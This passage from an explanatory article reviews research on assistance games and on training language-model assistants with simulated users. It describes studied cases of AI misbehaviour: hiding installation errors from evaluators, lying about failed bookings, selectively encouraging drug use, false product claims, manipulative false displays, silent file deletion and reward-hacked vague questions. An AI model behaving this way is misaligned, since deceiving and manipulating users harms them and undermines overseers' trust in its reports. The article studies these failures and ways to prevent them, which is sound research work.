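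In another respect, the fixed plan made it harder for the assistant to show a benefit. A practised person following a visible blueprint probably wastes few actions, so the assistant could reduce their number only by doing useful work itself. But because success meant matching the blueprint, the study couldn't show whether people would prefer the houses they designed with such an assistant. An assistant that has learned what most houses look like might, for example, steer its user towards a more ordinary one.

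### Later work

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues later called AssistanceZero "empirically performant", but said that learning to play assistance games with a proof of optimality remained an open problem. Stuart Russell co-wrote both their paper and the AssistanceZero paper, so the assessment is not independent.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, at Princeton, still consider the general problem intractable, while Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that assistance games are tractable. These conclusions seem to conflict because the two papers apply different standards. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac want a robot that can calculate an optimal strategy while it works. AssistanceZero does most of its computation in training, and nobody knows how far the resulting assistant is from the best possible one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's method has a guarantee, but they tested it only on their two-shape problem,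 without human participants.

According to Gensyn, the assistant in its BlockAssist demonstration starts with only a basic knowledge of the game's commands and trains on a recording of the user's play after each session. This could in principle adapt the assistant to one person's habits over many games, whereas the fixed assistant in the study could adapt only within a single game. Gensyn also claims that the approach scales better than RLHF because it collects preference data automatically, without anyone labeling it.

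Gensyn's *BlockAssist (Paused)* says users could upload their trained models and have their participation recorded on the company's network. Neither the announcement nor the documentation reports how many actions the assistant saved, or whether it became more helpful with practice.

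## Do assistance games remove the incentive to deceive?

Laidlaw and colleagues also claim that assistance games remove incentives for deception. Their comparison with imitation doesn't test this claim, which rests on an argument with five steps:

1. RLHF rewards a model for output that evaluators approve of.
2. Evaluators see only part of what the model did, and they can misjudge the part they see.
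3. A model can therefore earn reward by looking good instead of doing well.
4. In an assistance game, the reward depends on θ and on what happens in the world. The human's opinion of the assistant doesn't affect it.
5. Fooling her therefore earns nothing in itself.

A proof and experiments support steps 1 to 3, which are about RLHF. Steps 4 and 5 follow from the definition of an assistance game. But misleading the human might still be a good way to earn the shared reward, and the reward that developers use in training might differ from the one in the definition.

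### How hiding an error can pay

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF with evaluators who see only part of what happens. In one example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics cards. The evaluator sees only a log, and the assistant can suppress error messages. If it does, a failed CUDA installation leaves the same log as if the assistant had stopped after installing the drivers.

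Installing only the drivers has a return of 1, and installing both the drivers and CUDA has a return of 11. If CUDA fails to install and the failure appears in the log, the return is −4. Suppose a hidden failure has a return of −5, CUDA installs successfully 80 per cent of the time, and an evaluator who sees no message about CUDA thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a hidden failure. She values that log at 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5, or 0.4.

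| What the assistant does | True average return | Average return as it looks to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Installs the drivers and stops | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Tries to install CUDA and logs any error | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| Tries to install CUDA and hides any error | 7.80 | 8.88 |

Standard RLHF assumes the evaluator sees everything. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF learns the returns in the last column and trains the assistant to hide errors. Honest logging would look better to the evaluator only if she thought a hidden failure was more than 83 per cent likely.

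Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. If G is the true return of a sequence of events and G_obs is the return it appears to have to the evaluator, her overestimate is max(0, G_obs − G). A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to another policy if it increases both her average overestimate and the average G_obs. Hiding errors raises her average overestimate from 0 to 1.08.

An evaluator who is too suspicious causes the opposite problem, called overjustification. The assistant's policy reduces her average underestimate of the return, max(0, G − G_obs), but lowers the true return. Suppose that CUDA installs successfully only 30 per cent of the time. Trying to install it has an average return of only 0.5, so the assistant should stop after installing the drivers. But if the evaluator is 90 per cent sure that a log without a CUDA message hides a failure, she estimates the return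 from stopping at −4.4. The assistant therefore learns to attempt the installation with full logging, to show her that it isn't hiding a failure.

Lang and colleagues proved that this kind of RLHF can go wrong in only two ways, deceptive inflation and overjustification. If the policy that looks best isn't truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, the first must show one or both relative to the second. The proof assumes that each state always produces the same observation. It covers only what the training objective favours, so we can't infer from it how often real training finds such a policy.

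They also gave the learning algorithm an exact model of what the evaluator believed. In four small tests, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. The modified version found it in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, it still hid errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant has suppressed errors, so nobody can tell from the evaluator's comparisons whether she prefers to have errors suppressed. An assistance game could face the same limit if the human's actions never revealed that preference.

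### Language models trained on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Most experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training and behaved well in almost all test conversations.

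In one setting, the model tried to book a trip for a user, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a poor rating if the model mentioned it. The model learned to claim that it had made the booking, to act as if it hadn't tried yet, or to talk the user out of going. Harmful behaviour like this appeared within a few rounds of training, although the model could find better-rated replies only by random sampling. Versions of Google's Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour.

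In another setting, users told the model about a temptation such as drug use, and some gave good ratings to replies that encouraged it. Even when these users made up only 2 per cent of the population, the model learned to recognise and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Giving these users appropriate advice too would have lost reward in 2 per cent of the conversations. Because the model encouraged only these users, the problem was hard to detect, and the trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

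These users could see everything the model wrote to them, so the argument against RLHF doesn't require hidden actions. An evaluator who sees everything but approves of bad advice can also reward manipulation.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding safety examples to the training data had little effect, even when the examples made up 75 per cent of the data. They also used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the trained model from lying about failed bookings, but it instead learned to discourage people from booking. For example, it might ask whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

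The main weakness of this evidence is that the researchers designed the simulated users to give ratings that a model could exploit. The experiments show what training can do with such ratings, but not how many real people would give them. This matters less given the result for the 2 per cent group, because a small number of vulnerable users would be enough to produce the effect.

### When a well-meaning assistant hides information

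Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) tested the other half of the argument in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, which studies games where the human and the assistant can each see things that the other can't. Stuart Russell, one of the framework's main supporters, is a co-author of this paper too.

They began with a case that supports Laidlaw and colleagues' claim. An assistant is installing software on a machine where logging is off, and it can turn logging on first. The installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she does nothing and both players get 0. With a log, she runs the experiment only after a success, and both players get 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns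 logging on and reveals its failures.

The assistant gets more reward for being honest here because the human still has a decision to make after the installation. If the game ended with the installation, the assistant would get the same reward whether it revealed a failure or hid it. Removing the reward for deception makes an assistant honest only if the truth is also useful to the human before the game ends.

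Emmons and colleagues then looked for cases where an optimal assistant hides information. They say an action interferes with observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but tell the human more. They found three reasons for an assistant to do this.

One reason for an assistant to withhold information is that it has no other way to share something it knows. Suppose a user asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which ones will work with her other software. If six versions are available and three are compatible, she has a 50 per cent chance of picking a compatible one from the full list. Leaving out the incompatible versions raises this to 100 per cent.

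Whether this misleads her depends on whether she knows that the assistant removes incompatible versions. If she does, she learns more from the shorter list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues proved that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't hide information in this sense. If she doesn't know about the filtering, she may conclude that the missing versions aren't available, which does no harm to this installation but could mislead her later.

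If the assistant can send unlimited messages without penalty, it can name the compatible versions and leave the list unchanged. Emmons and colleagues still think interference matters in practice, because reading messages takes time and people may not understand them.

An assistant might also hide information to find out what someone wants. In one example, a person chooses between two computers for a job. Both have fast ordinary processors, but the assistant makes one appear to have fast graphics processors instead. Her choice then reveals which kind she prefers, which helps the assistant choose for her later.

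Suppose getting the right kind of computer is worth 1 and getting her preferred brand of processor is worth 0.1. The false display lowers the reward on the first job by about 0.05, because she no longer chooses by brand. If the assistant had no idea which kind she preferred, finding out would raise the reward on the later job by 0.5. The false display therefore increases the shared reward by about 0.45, even though most people would call it a lie.

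This example is the most troubling of the three. The assistant has no reason to trick her if she can tell it what she prefers or is willing to choose a slightly worse computer to signal her preference. But Emmons and colleagues point out that asking her before every decision would be cumbersome. The reward function could also include a penalty for tricking her, which would remove the incentive if the penalty were greater than 0.45. The designers would have to add that penalty, because the definition of an assistance game doesn't include one.

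The third reason is that people make mistakes. Someone has to choose between two options for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show her a long manual with the exact values or a short summary that says only which option is better. With the summary, she chooses between average values of 4 and 0. Under Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, the results are:

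- With the summary, she chooses correctly 98 per cent of the time, for an average reward of 3.93.
- With the manual, she chooses correctly 73 per cent of the time when the better option is worth 1 and 99.9 per cent when it is worth 7. Her average reward is 3.86.

The summary is true and slightly more useful, so hiding the details is harmless here. But the same reasoning can justify taking a decision away from someone. In a simulation by Emmons and colleagues, a person chooses one of five products. She sees one attribute of each product, while the assistant sees a second attribute of only two products. The assistant can hide products from her. When she chooses almost at random, its best policy is to hide all but one, even though it knows less about the products than she does.

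Emmons and colleagues call all this interference instead of deception because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form well-calibrated beliefs. She may be more uncertain, but the assistant can't systematically mislead her. This defence works in theory, where the policy is part of the solution, but someone using a trained neural network will rarely know exactly when it hides things.

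### If the assistant is wrong about the person

In the product game, each attribute is a random number between 0 and 1, and the reward is the sum of the chosen product's two attributes. Someone who chooses at random earns 1.0 on average, or 1.21 if the assistant uses what it knows about two of the products to remove all but one. But a person who reliably picks the product with the best attribute she can see earns 1.33 without any interference. An assistant that mistook her for a random chooser would therefore lower her average reward by 0.12.

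An incorrect prior can cause similar harm. Suppose an assistant is about to delete old files. Deleting them is worth 1 if the user wants this and −5 if she doesn't, and keeping them is worth 0. The assistant can delete them silently, or announce its plan and let her stop it. She makes the right decision 90 per cent of the time.

If there is a 70 per cent chance that she wants the files deleted, announcing the plan is worth 0.48 on average and deleting them silently is worth −0.8. An assistant whose prior wrongly puts that chance at 99 per cent will calculate 0.89 for announcing and 0.94 for silence, so it says nothing, because it considers any objection from her more likely to be a slip than a real preference. She then has no chance to object, so the assistant also loses the evidence that could have corrected its belief. If she never made mistakes, announcing would be at least as good as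 silence under any prior.

A defender of assistance games can reply that this assistant is mistaken about how to help but still gains nothing from being trusted or liked. Better data could correct the mistake, whereas an approval-seeking model can become better at fooling people as it learns more about them. Lang and colleagues give this reply some support. They proved that if perfect knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs would be enough to identify the returns, then small errors in a model of those beliefs cause only small errors in the learned returns.

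However, that proof is about RLHF and covers only small errors. The reply also implies that the assistant's honesty depends on its model of the human. Laidlaw and colleagues call an accurate human model essential, but theirs came from recordings of only five people.

### If a judge stands in for the goal

An assistance game rewards the assistant according to θ, so developers need a way to calculate that reward during training. In the Minecraft game, the blueprint made this easy. For programming, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that θ could be a set of tests that the code should pass. There is no obvious equivalent for an essay or advice. Developers might give another language model a description of the user's goal and ask it to score the result.

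The assistant would then get more reward by raising the judge's score, whether or not it had done what the user wanted. If the judge saw only the final answer, or believed a false claim about how the assistant had produced it, the problem with RLHF would return. In the booking experiment, GPT-4o-mini only filtered the training examples, but the model still learned a kind of manipulation that this filtering did not remove.

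Defenders can reply that a judge in training has advantages over a human rater. The developers choose the simulated user's goal, so they can give the judge that exact goal. They can also show the judge every action the assistant took, including failed ones.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a full record to train against deception. One model acts as the agent and earns reward for results that look good. Another, the monitor, reads everything the agent did and earns reward for exposing deception. A verifier, also a language model, checks each accusation against the record, and the agent receives a penalty for every accusation the verifier accepts.

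A perfect verifier scores the monitor +c for a correct accusation, 0 for correctly reporting no deception, and −c for any false report. Li and colleagues proved that if the penalty outweighs what the agent can gain by deceiving, the monitor reports accurately and the agent's best policy is honest. The verifier can make some mistakes without changing this result. Correct reports score at least c more than incorrect ones, so they still score higher if every average score is within c/2 of the right one. The penalty must also still outweigh the agent's gain from deceiving after these errors.

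The experiments covered three kinds of task and used small models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. On the role-playing tasks, the method reduced deception 26 per cent better than the strongest alternative. It also worked when a weaker model monitored a stronger agent. This suggests that better judges can help, but the method only adds penalties to a reward that is still based on appearances. The agents didn't share a reward with a human whose goal they had to infer, so the results don't show what an assistance game would achieve.

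### If the assistant can change what someone wants

The basic assistance game also assumes that θ stays fixed. If the assistant can influence θ, the designers have to decide whether to reward it for satisfying the person's original preference or her new one.

Suppose someone wants a pitched roof, which takes 20 steps to build, and a flat roof takes eight. With a discount factor of 0.95, a finished roof is worth 0.36 after 20 steps. If the assistant could spend four steps persuading her to want a flat roof and then build it, the roof would be worth 0.54 under her new preference. An assistant that earned reward for satisfying whatever she prefers at the time would therefore try to change her mind. It wouldn't need to fool her about the roof it built, because by then she would want a flat one.

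Rewarding the assistant according to her original preference removes this incentive. But if she later changed her mind for good reasons, the assistant would have an incentive to keep building the pitched roof.

A defender could reply that θ could describe what she would still want after learning more, rather than her current opinion. An assistant could then help her discover her preferences without gaining anything by changing them. The assistive bandit did this for a simple case, where θ was the true value of each arm. This approach works when experience can show her she was mistaken, but if the assistant's persuasion changes her taste in roofs, there may be no correct answer to discover. Emmons and colleagues' proofs don't settle this problem because they also keep θ fixed.

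Williams and colleagues studied a related case, in which the model maximised ratings rather than playing an assistance game. The simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and tended to give better ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the dangers, which made users much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup was unrealistic, but it shows that a reward based on people's later satisfaction can favour influencing their choices.

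### What experiments have measured

The AssistanceZero experiments don't test whether assistance games remove the incentive to deceive. Every block was in view and the assistant had no way to talk, so it couldn't hide a mistake or make a false claim. Laidlaw and colleagues support their claim about deception with an argument about the reward, and they didn't measure whether their assistant was more honest than one trained on approval. Measuring that would require a game in which the assistant could benefit from a false impression, such as one where the person can't see the whole building and has to rely on the assistant's reports.

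*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. It tests what happens when people judge a chatbot's advice after learning how it turned out. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the chatbot gives advice, and a language model simulates what the user decides and what happens next. A judge then rates the advice in light of this outcome.

The simulated outcomes can be wrong without giving the chatbot a reason to mislead anyone. The simulator predicts them without using the chatbot's claims about the product, so a false claim can't make the outcome look better.

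In the main task, the chatbot advised a shopper who was choosing between three products. Only the chatbot could see a table of their features. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings learned to make false claims. In one example, it told a shopper who needed a television with 8K resolution that two of the televisions had it, when neither did. The chatbot trained on ratings given after the outcome correctly said that none of the three had it.

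Liang and colleagues then ran a study with 200 people, half of whom used each chatbot. Each person received a requirement for the product and could ask about that feature and the price. True utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the requirement. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price of the one the person chose.

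| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were almost equally satisfied with the two chatbots until they learned what they had bought. The differences in later satisfaction, utility and regret were large (p < 0.001 for each). This is good evidence that training on immediate approval can produce harmful advice, and that judging advice by its outcome can prevent much of the harm.

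The experiment supports the reasoning behind assistance games, since information about the outcome brought the training reward closer to what the shopper wanted. But it didn't test an assistance game. The chatbot still learned from ratings, and Liang and colleagues didn't train it to plan with a belief about the shopper's goal. The participants also chose from a few fixed questions and received replies that the chatbot had generated in advance, so it couldn't adapt its claims to each person.

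People can correct a rating in hindsight only if they find out what went wrong. In this study, people who bought nothing received no further information before their second rating. If a chatbot had talked them out of a suitable product, as the booking model did with trips, they had no reason to lower its rating.

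## Language-model assistants trained on simulated users

Laidlaw and colleagues end their paper by sketching how to extend their approach from Minecraft to chatbots. During training, one language model would play a person with a task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. They did not test this, but other researchers have trained language models in similar ways, usually without calling the setup an assistance game.

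### The recipe as a game

Each part of the proposal matches a part of the formal definition:

| Part of the game | In the proposed training |
|---|---|
| State s | All the messages so far |
| Actions a^H and a^R | The person's and the assistant's messages, in turn |
| Reward parameters θ | A written description of a task, or tests that a program should pass |
| Prior over θ | A large collection of such tasks |
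| Human policy π_H | A language model told to act as someone with the task, perhaps fine-tuned on real chats |
| Reward R | Another model's judgement of whether the task is complete at the end, or the test results |

The game ends when the person ends the conversation. Because the simulated user's policy is fixed, the assistant faces an assistance POMDP.

Suppose a user asks for a program that removes duplicate customers, but doesn't say whether two records with the same email address and different names count as duplicates. If both readings are equally likely, a guess passes the hidden tests half the time, so its expected reward is 0.5. If asking the user would resolve the ambiguity and the extra turn is discounted by a factor of 0.95, the expected reward for asking is 0.95. The assistant should guess only if it is more than 95 per cent sure which reading is right.

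The sketch doesn't include a penalty for asking questions. If all the reward comes at the end without a discount, the assistant earns as much after asking twenty questions as after asking one, unless the simulated user gives up first. Laidlaw and colleagues also expect hidden tests to reward the assistant for finding bugs the person would miss, which is part of their argument about deception.

### Two systems from 2025

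*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on simulated continuations of a conversation, so a reply can earn reward for its effect on later turns. In these simulations, a language model plays a user whose intent the assistant can't see. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of reward as a mixture of task performance, efficiency and engagement, and mentions tests on writing tasks with real users. Engagement isn't necessarily part of what a user wants, so this reward only partly matches the one that the user and assistant share in an assistance game.

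*UserRL* (2025) also trains assistants in conversations with simulated users, on tasks such as travel planning and puzzles, and compares several ways of rewarding success. Its test with real people was a preliminary study with five participants. Pranav M R and colleagues criticise the protocol as simplified and vulnerable to data leakage, where information about the test reaches the system in advance.

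### Hiding details on purpose

Pranav M R and colleagues built a task in which they knew exactly what each request left out. They split detailed descriptions of photographs into separate details and hid between 1 and 15 details from each. A language model then rewrote the remaining details as an ordinary request for an image.

The assistant was Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. It could question a simulated user who had the complete description but was supposed to answer only what the assistant asked. It then wrote a final description for an image generator. Its reward was:

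u = (hidden details in the final description) / (all hidden details)

A third model checked each detail with a yes-or-no question, such as whether there was a cat on the left. The training algorithm ran 32 conversations from each request and compared each conversation's reward with the average of the 32. If ten details were hidden, a conversation that recovered six when the average was four scored +0.2. A detail that the assistant could guess from the request would appear in most of the 32 conversations, so guessing it earned little advantage.

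Both models were tested on new requests with a patient simulated user, and could ask one question per hidden detail. The untrained model recovered 28 per cent of the details and the trained model 78 per cent. When neither could ask questions, the untrained model recovered 15 per cent and the trained model 14 per cent. The training therefore improved the model's questions rather than its guesses.

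The training had not taught the model when to stop asking questions. During training, the number of questions matched the number of hidden details unless the user left early. When the trained assistants could decide for themselves when to stop, they usually asked too few questions and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer of the details. Training with simulated users who might lose patience didn't help with impatient users either. The assistant trained this way recovered 66 per cent of the details, compared with 69 per cent for the one trained with patient users.

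Pranav M R and colleagues then ran a preregistered study with 76 people. Each participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a matching image, and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15. They did this three times with the trained assistant and three times with the untrained one.

| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time in seconds | 534 | 440 |
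| Words in the conversation | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The trained assistant got better results from fewer questions, and the improvement in similarity remained significant after adjusting for the number of answers. But its questions were about 21 words longer. The reward did not penalize longer questions, so a long question that drew out several details could receive a higher reward than a short one.

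This is good evidence that training with a simulated user can improve the questions an assistant asks real people. The gains were small, though, given that the similarity score runs up to 1, and the study didn't measure whether people liked their images more. Participants could also look at the photograph throughout, whereas someone designing their own image may not yet know what they want.

### A helpful user who taught vague questions

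Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model, the clarifier, to ask questions on behalf of a separate LLM agent. In their simulated customer-service tasks, the agent handles shop orders or airline bookings by calling software tools. After each call, the clarifier decides whether to ask the customer a question.

The hidden variable is the customer's complete goal, G, written out in L tokens (words or parts of words). If x is the conversation so far, the reward for asking question Q and getting answer A is:

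R = (1/L) · [ log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x) ]

P is the probability that the clarifier's own language model assigns to the text of the true goal. The reward is positive if the exchange raises P, and zero if the clarifier asks nothing.

In one example, a customer wants to exchange black trainers for grey leather ones and pay with a particular gift card. If the assistant asks her to confirm that she still wants the grey pair, she says yes, which adds no information, and the reward is −0.05. If it asks how she wants to pay, she gives the gift card's number, and the reward is 0.65, which means each token of the goal became about 1.9 times as likely on average.

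In preliminary experiments, this reward produced a clarifier that kept asking vague questions. The failure developed like this:

1. The simulated customer was a language model with the complete goal and instructions to reveal it gradually.
2. The clarifier asked something like whether there was any additional information she would like to provide.
3. The simulated customer tended to treat this as a cue to reveal the next part of her goal.
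4. The new details made the text of the goal more probable, so the vague question earned a high reward.
5. The same question could work in any conversation, and again on the next turn. Training therefore reinforced it, and the clarifier soon settled into repeating it.

Deng and colleagues call the clarifier's habit of asking "anything else?" reward hacking. It worked on the simulated customer because she had a written list of everything she hadn't mentioned yet, but it failed in more complex situations that called for precise questions. A real customer who hears "anything else?" may not realize that the agent still needs to know how she will pay.

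For training, Deng and colleagues replaced the simulated customer with a stricter one. If the clarifier asks a vague question, the new customer replies "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked", or asks it to be more specific. If it produces placeholder text instead of a question, she asks who it is talking to. She gives information only when it bears directly on the current step. A vague question therefore reveals little or nothing, so the clarifier has to identify what is missing to earn a reward.

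The stricter simulated customer came from written instructions, not recordings of real customers. Deng and colleagues chose its replies to discourage a particular habit, so the change doesn't show that it behaves more like a person in other ways. They tested the clarifier with the original, more cooperative simulated customer, not with real people.

Deng and colleagues compared five agents with and without the clarifier, which had trained only on shop orders. The average success rate rose from 22.8 to 24.2 per cent on new shop tasks and from 24.5 to 29.9 per cent on airline tasks. There were only 50 airline tasks, so the airline gain amounts to fewer than three tasks per agent. They report an overall gain of 3.7 percentage points, but their figures for the individual agents average 3.4.

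The weakest agents had little to gain from clarification. One succeeded on 15.4 per cent of tasks without the clarifier, 17.8 per cent with it, and only 18 per cent when the customer stated her complete goal at the start. Most of its failures therefore came from carrying out the task rather than from misunderstanding the request.

The reward also measures information rather than usefulness. A surprising postcode can add as much to the reward as the choice between two products, even if the agent could have looked the postcode up. This is a milder version of the problem with the household robot that asks where to hide from aliens, because G contains only details of the task. But the clarifier's reward still doesn't depend on whether the agent succeeds.

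Answers can be unhelpful even without training. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) gave language models planning puzzles in which a person had stated only part of her goal. The models saw the plan she expected a robot to follow and had to name the missing goals. None asked a question unless told to. When they were told to, another language model that knew the true goals answered. The study involved no reward, training or real people.

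With the answers, Google's Gemma model identified the complete goal in 42 per cent of block-stacking puzzles, up from 13 per cent. But with the same prompt wording, a Qwen model did worse in four of the five kinds of puzzle. It added goals that the person didn't have in 36 per cent of its answers, up from 11 per cent. Some of the replies listed every goal, which left nothing to infer, and others contained false statements.

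### Training with a more realistic user

The usual simulated user is a language model prompted to play a user. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether this is good enough by training several copies of the same 3-billion-parameter assistant, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was a model prompted to play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on the human side of WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

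The hidden variable was a short summary of what the person in a real conversation had wanted. The simulated user had access to this summary, but the assistant didn't. At the end of each conversation, two other models with access to the summary each scored the assistant from 0 to 10, and the average was its reward.

In the human study, 283 people worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Each saw replies from two assistants side by side for at least five turns and chose the better reply each turn. Suh and colleagues also used WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users with a checklist for each request.

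| Comparison | Win rate with real people | Win rate on WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the role-playing user, against the untrained assistant | 50.6% | 55.4% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user, against the untrained assistant | 58.1% | 68.4% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user, against the one trained with the role-playing user | 57.3% | 63.9% |

Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score with that simulated user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but with real people the trained assistant did no better than the untrained one. The Overcooked agents that practised with copies of themselves had the same problem. Role-playing models tend to be cooperative and write tidy messages, while real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get annoyed.

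Adding real opening messages and a variety of personalities to the role-playing user narrowed the gap on WildBench but didn't close it. A larger role-playing model brought no significant improvement. When Suh and colleagues enlarged the fine-tuned user from 14 to 32 billion parameters, the resulting assistant's win rate over the untrained one rose from 68 to 75 per cent. More capable models may write more fluently but no more like users, unless they learn from what users wrote.

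Given these results, success with a role-playing user is weak evidence of success with people. The results don't show that CollabLLM failed, because Suh and colleagues used a different reward and assistant. The fine-tuned user's advantage was largest in tasks such as creative writing and was not significant in mathematics or coding. Participants judged each reply as soon as they saw it, so the study measured immediate preference, not whether the finished text served its purpose.

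### A simulated user who grades the assistant

Using a separate judge increases the computation needed for training. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, removed the judge by having the simulated user rate the assistant. Before each message, their simulator writes a note that the assistant never sees. The note contains a thought about the last reply, whether the reply followed the instructions, and a rating from 1 to 5. The real users in WildChat left no such notes, so Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred them from the conversations.

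Naous and colleagues compared the simulators' ratings with those that people had given in 909 other conversations. The correlation was 0.38 to 0.40 for the trained simulators, depending on their size, and 0.24 to 0.34 for untrained models told to play a user. Even the trained simulators' ratings failed to account for much of what makes people satisfied.

They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant to maximise the average rating, again hiding the user's intent from it. On WildBench, the assistant met 28.8 per cent of the checklist items before training and 41.4 per cent afterwards. Training with the same simulated user but a separate judge gave 41.1 per cent, and training with a role-playing user and a judge gave 39.8. Replacing the judge with the user's own ratings therefore made less difference than the variation between repeated tests. The lead over the role-playing user with a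 judge, more than 1.5 points, was about twice that variation. The main benefit of removing the judge was to cut the computation for training by more than half. Another language model scored the assistants, and no real people tried them.

The reward here is the user's opinion of the assistant, unlike in an assistance game. Naous and colleagues told Gemini to consider only what a user could realistically notice. This makes the simulated user more lifelike, but an assistant that hid a failed booking from such a user could still get a good rating. Suh and colleagues' judges do compare the conversation with the user's intent, but they can also miss a false claim.

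### How close this comes to an assistance game

The 2026 training methods all hide the user's intent from the assistant and let it learn about that intent over several turns, but they reward different things. Pranav M R and colleagues score the final description, while Suh and colleagues score the whole conversation. Deng and colleagues reward the information from each exchange, and Naous and colleagues average the user's opinion over the turns.

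None of these assistants keeps an explicit belief that assigns a probability to each possible goal. The clarifier comes closest, but it calculates only the probability of the true goal, and only during training. The assistants also do not plan by simulating the user's possible replies before they write, so any foresight has to be learned in training.

These omissions don't by themselves rule out an assistance game, because an assistance game is a problem, not a method for solving it. The network in the assistive bandit had no explicit belief, and AssistanceZero's assistant could act without search after training. The language-model studies don't test whether search or goal prediction during training would help their assistants.

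The order of asking and acting has a greater effect on what these assistants can do. The image assistant asks all its questions before it writes anything, and the user's answers only provide information. This is two-phase communicative assistance, which Shah and colleagues proved equivalent to reward learning. The assistant could gain more from the assistance framework by showing the user a rough image early and learning from her reaction.

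The customer-service agent starts work before all the questions have been asked, but it doesn't plan for later questions. In one case, a passenger wanted a better cabin and had a budget of "up to $600", but it wasn't clear whether that covered only the upgrade or the whole cost. The agent made the upgrade before the clarifier asked which was meant. Deng and colleagues had trained the clarifier alone, so the agent had not learned to wait for it. They suggest training the two together.

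All the assistants trained in the 2026 studies were small open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Google employs some of the researchers behind the self-grading user, but their experiment isn't evidence that Google trains its commercial assistants this way.

The users in these studies also can't do any of the work themselves, unlike the builders in Minecraft. The coding assistant trained for empowerment does write in the same file as the programmer, but it doesn't try to infer her goal. A writing assistant that shared a document with its user could both edit the text and infer her goal. For example, if she deleted one joke from a speech, it might infer that she wanted a more serious tone and revise the other jokes without her explaining.
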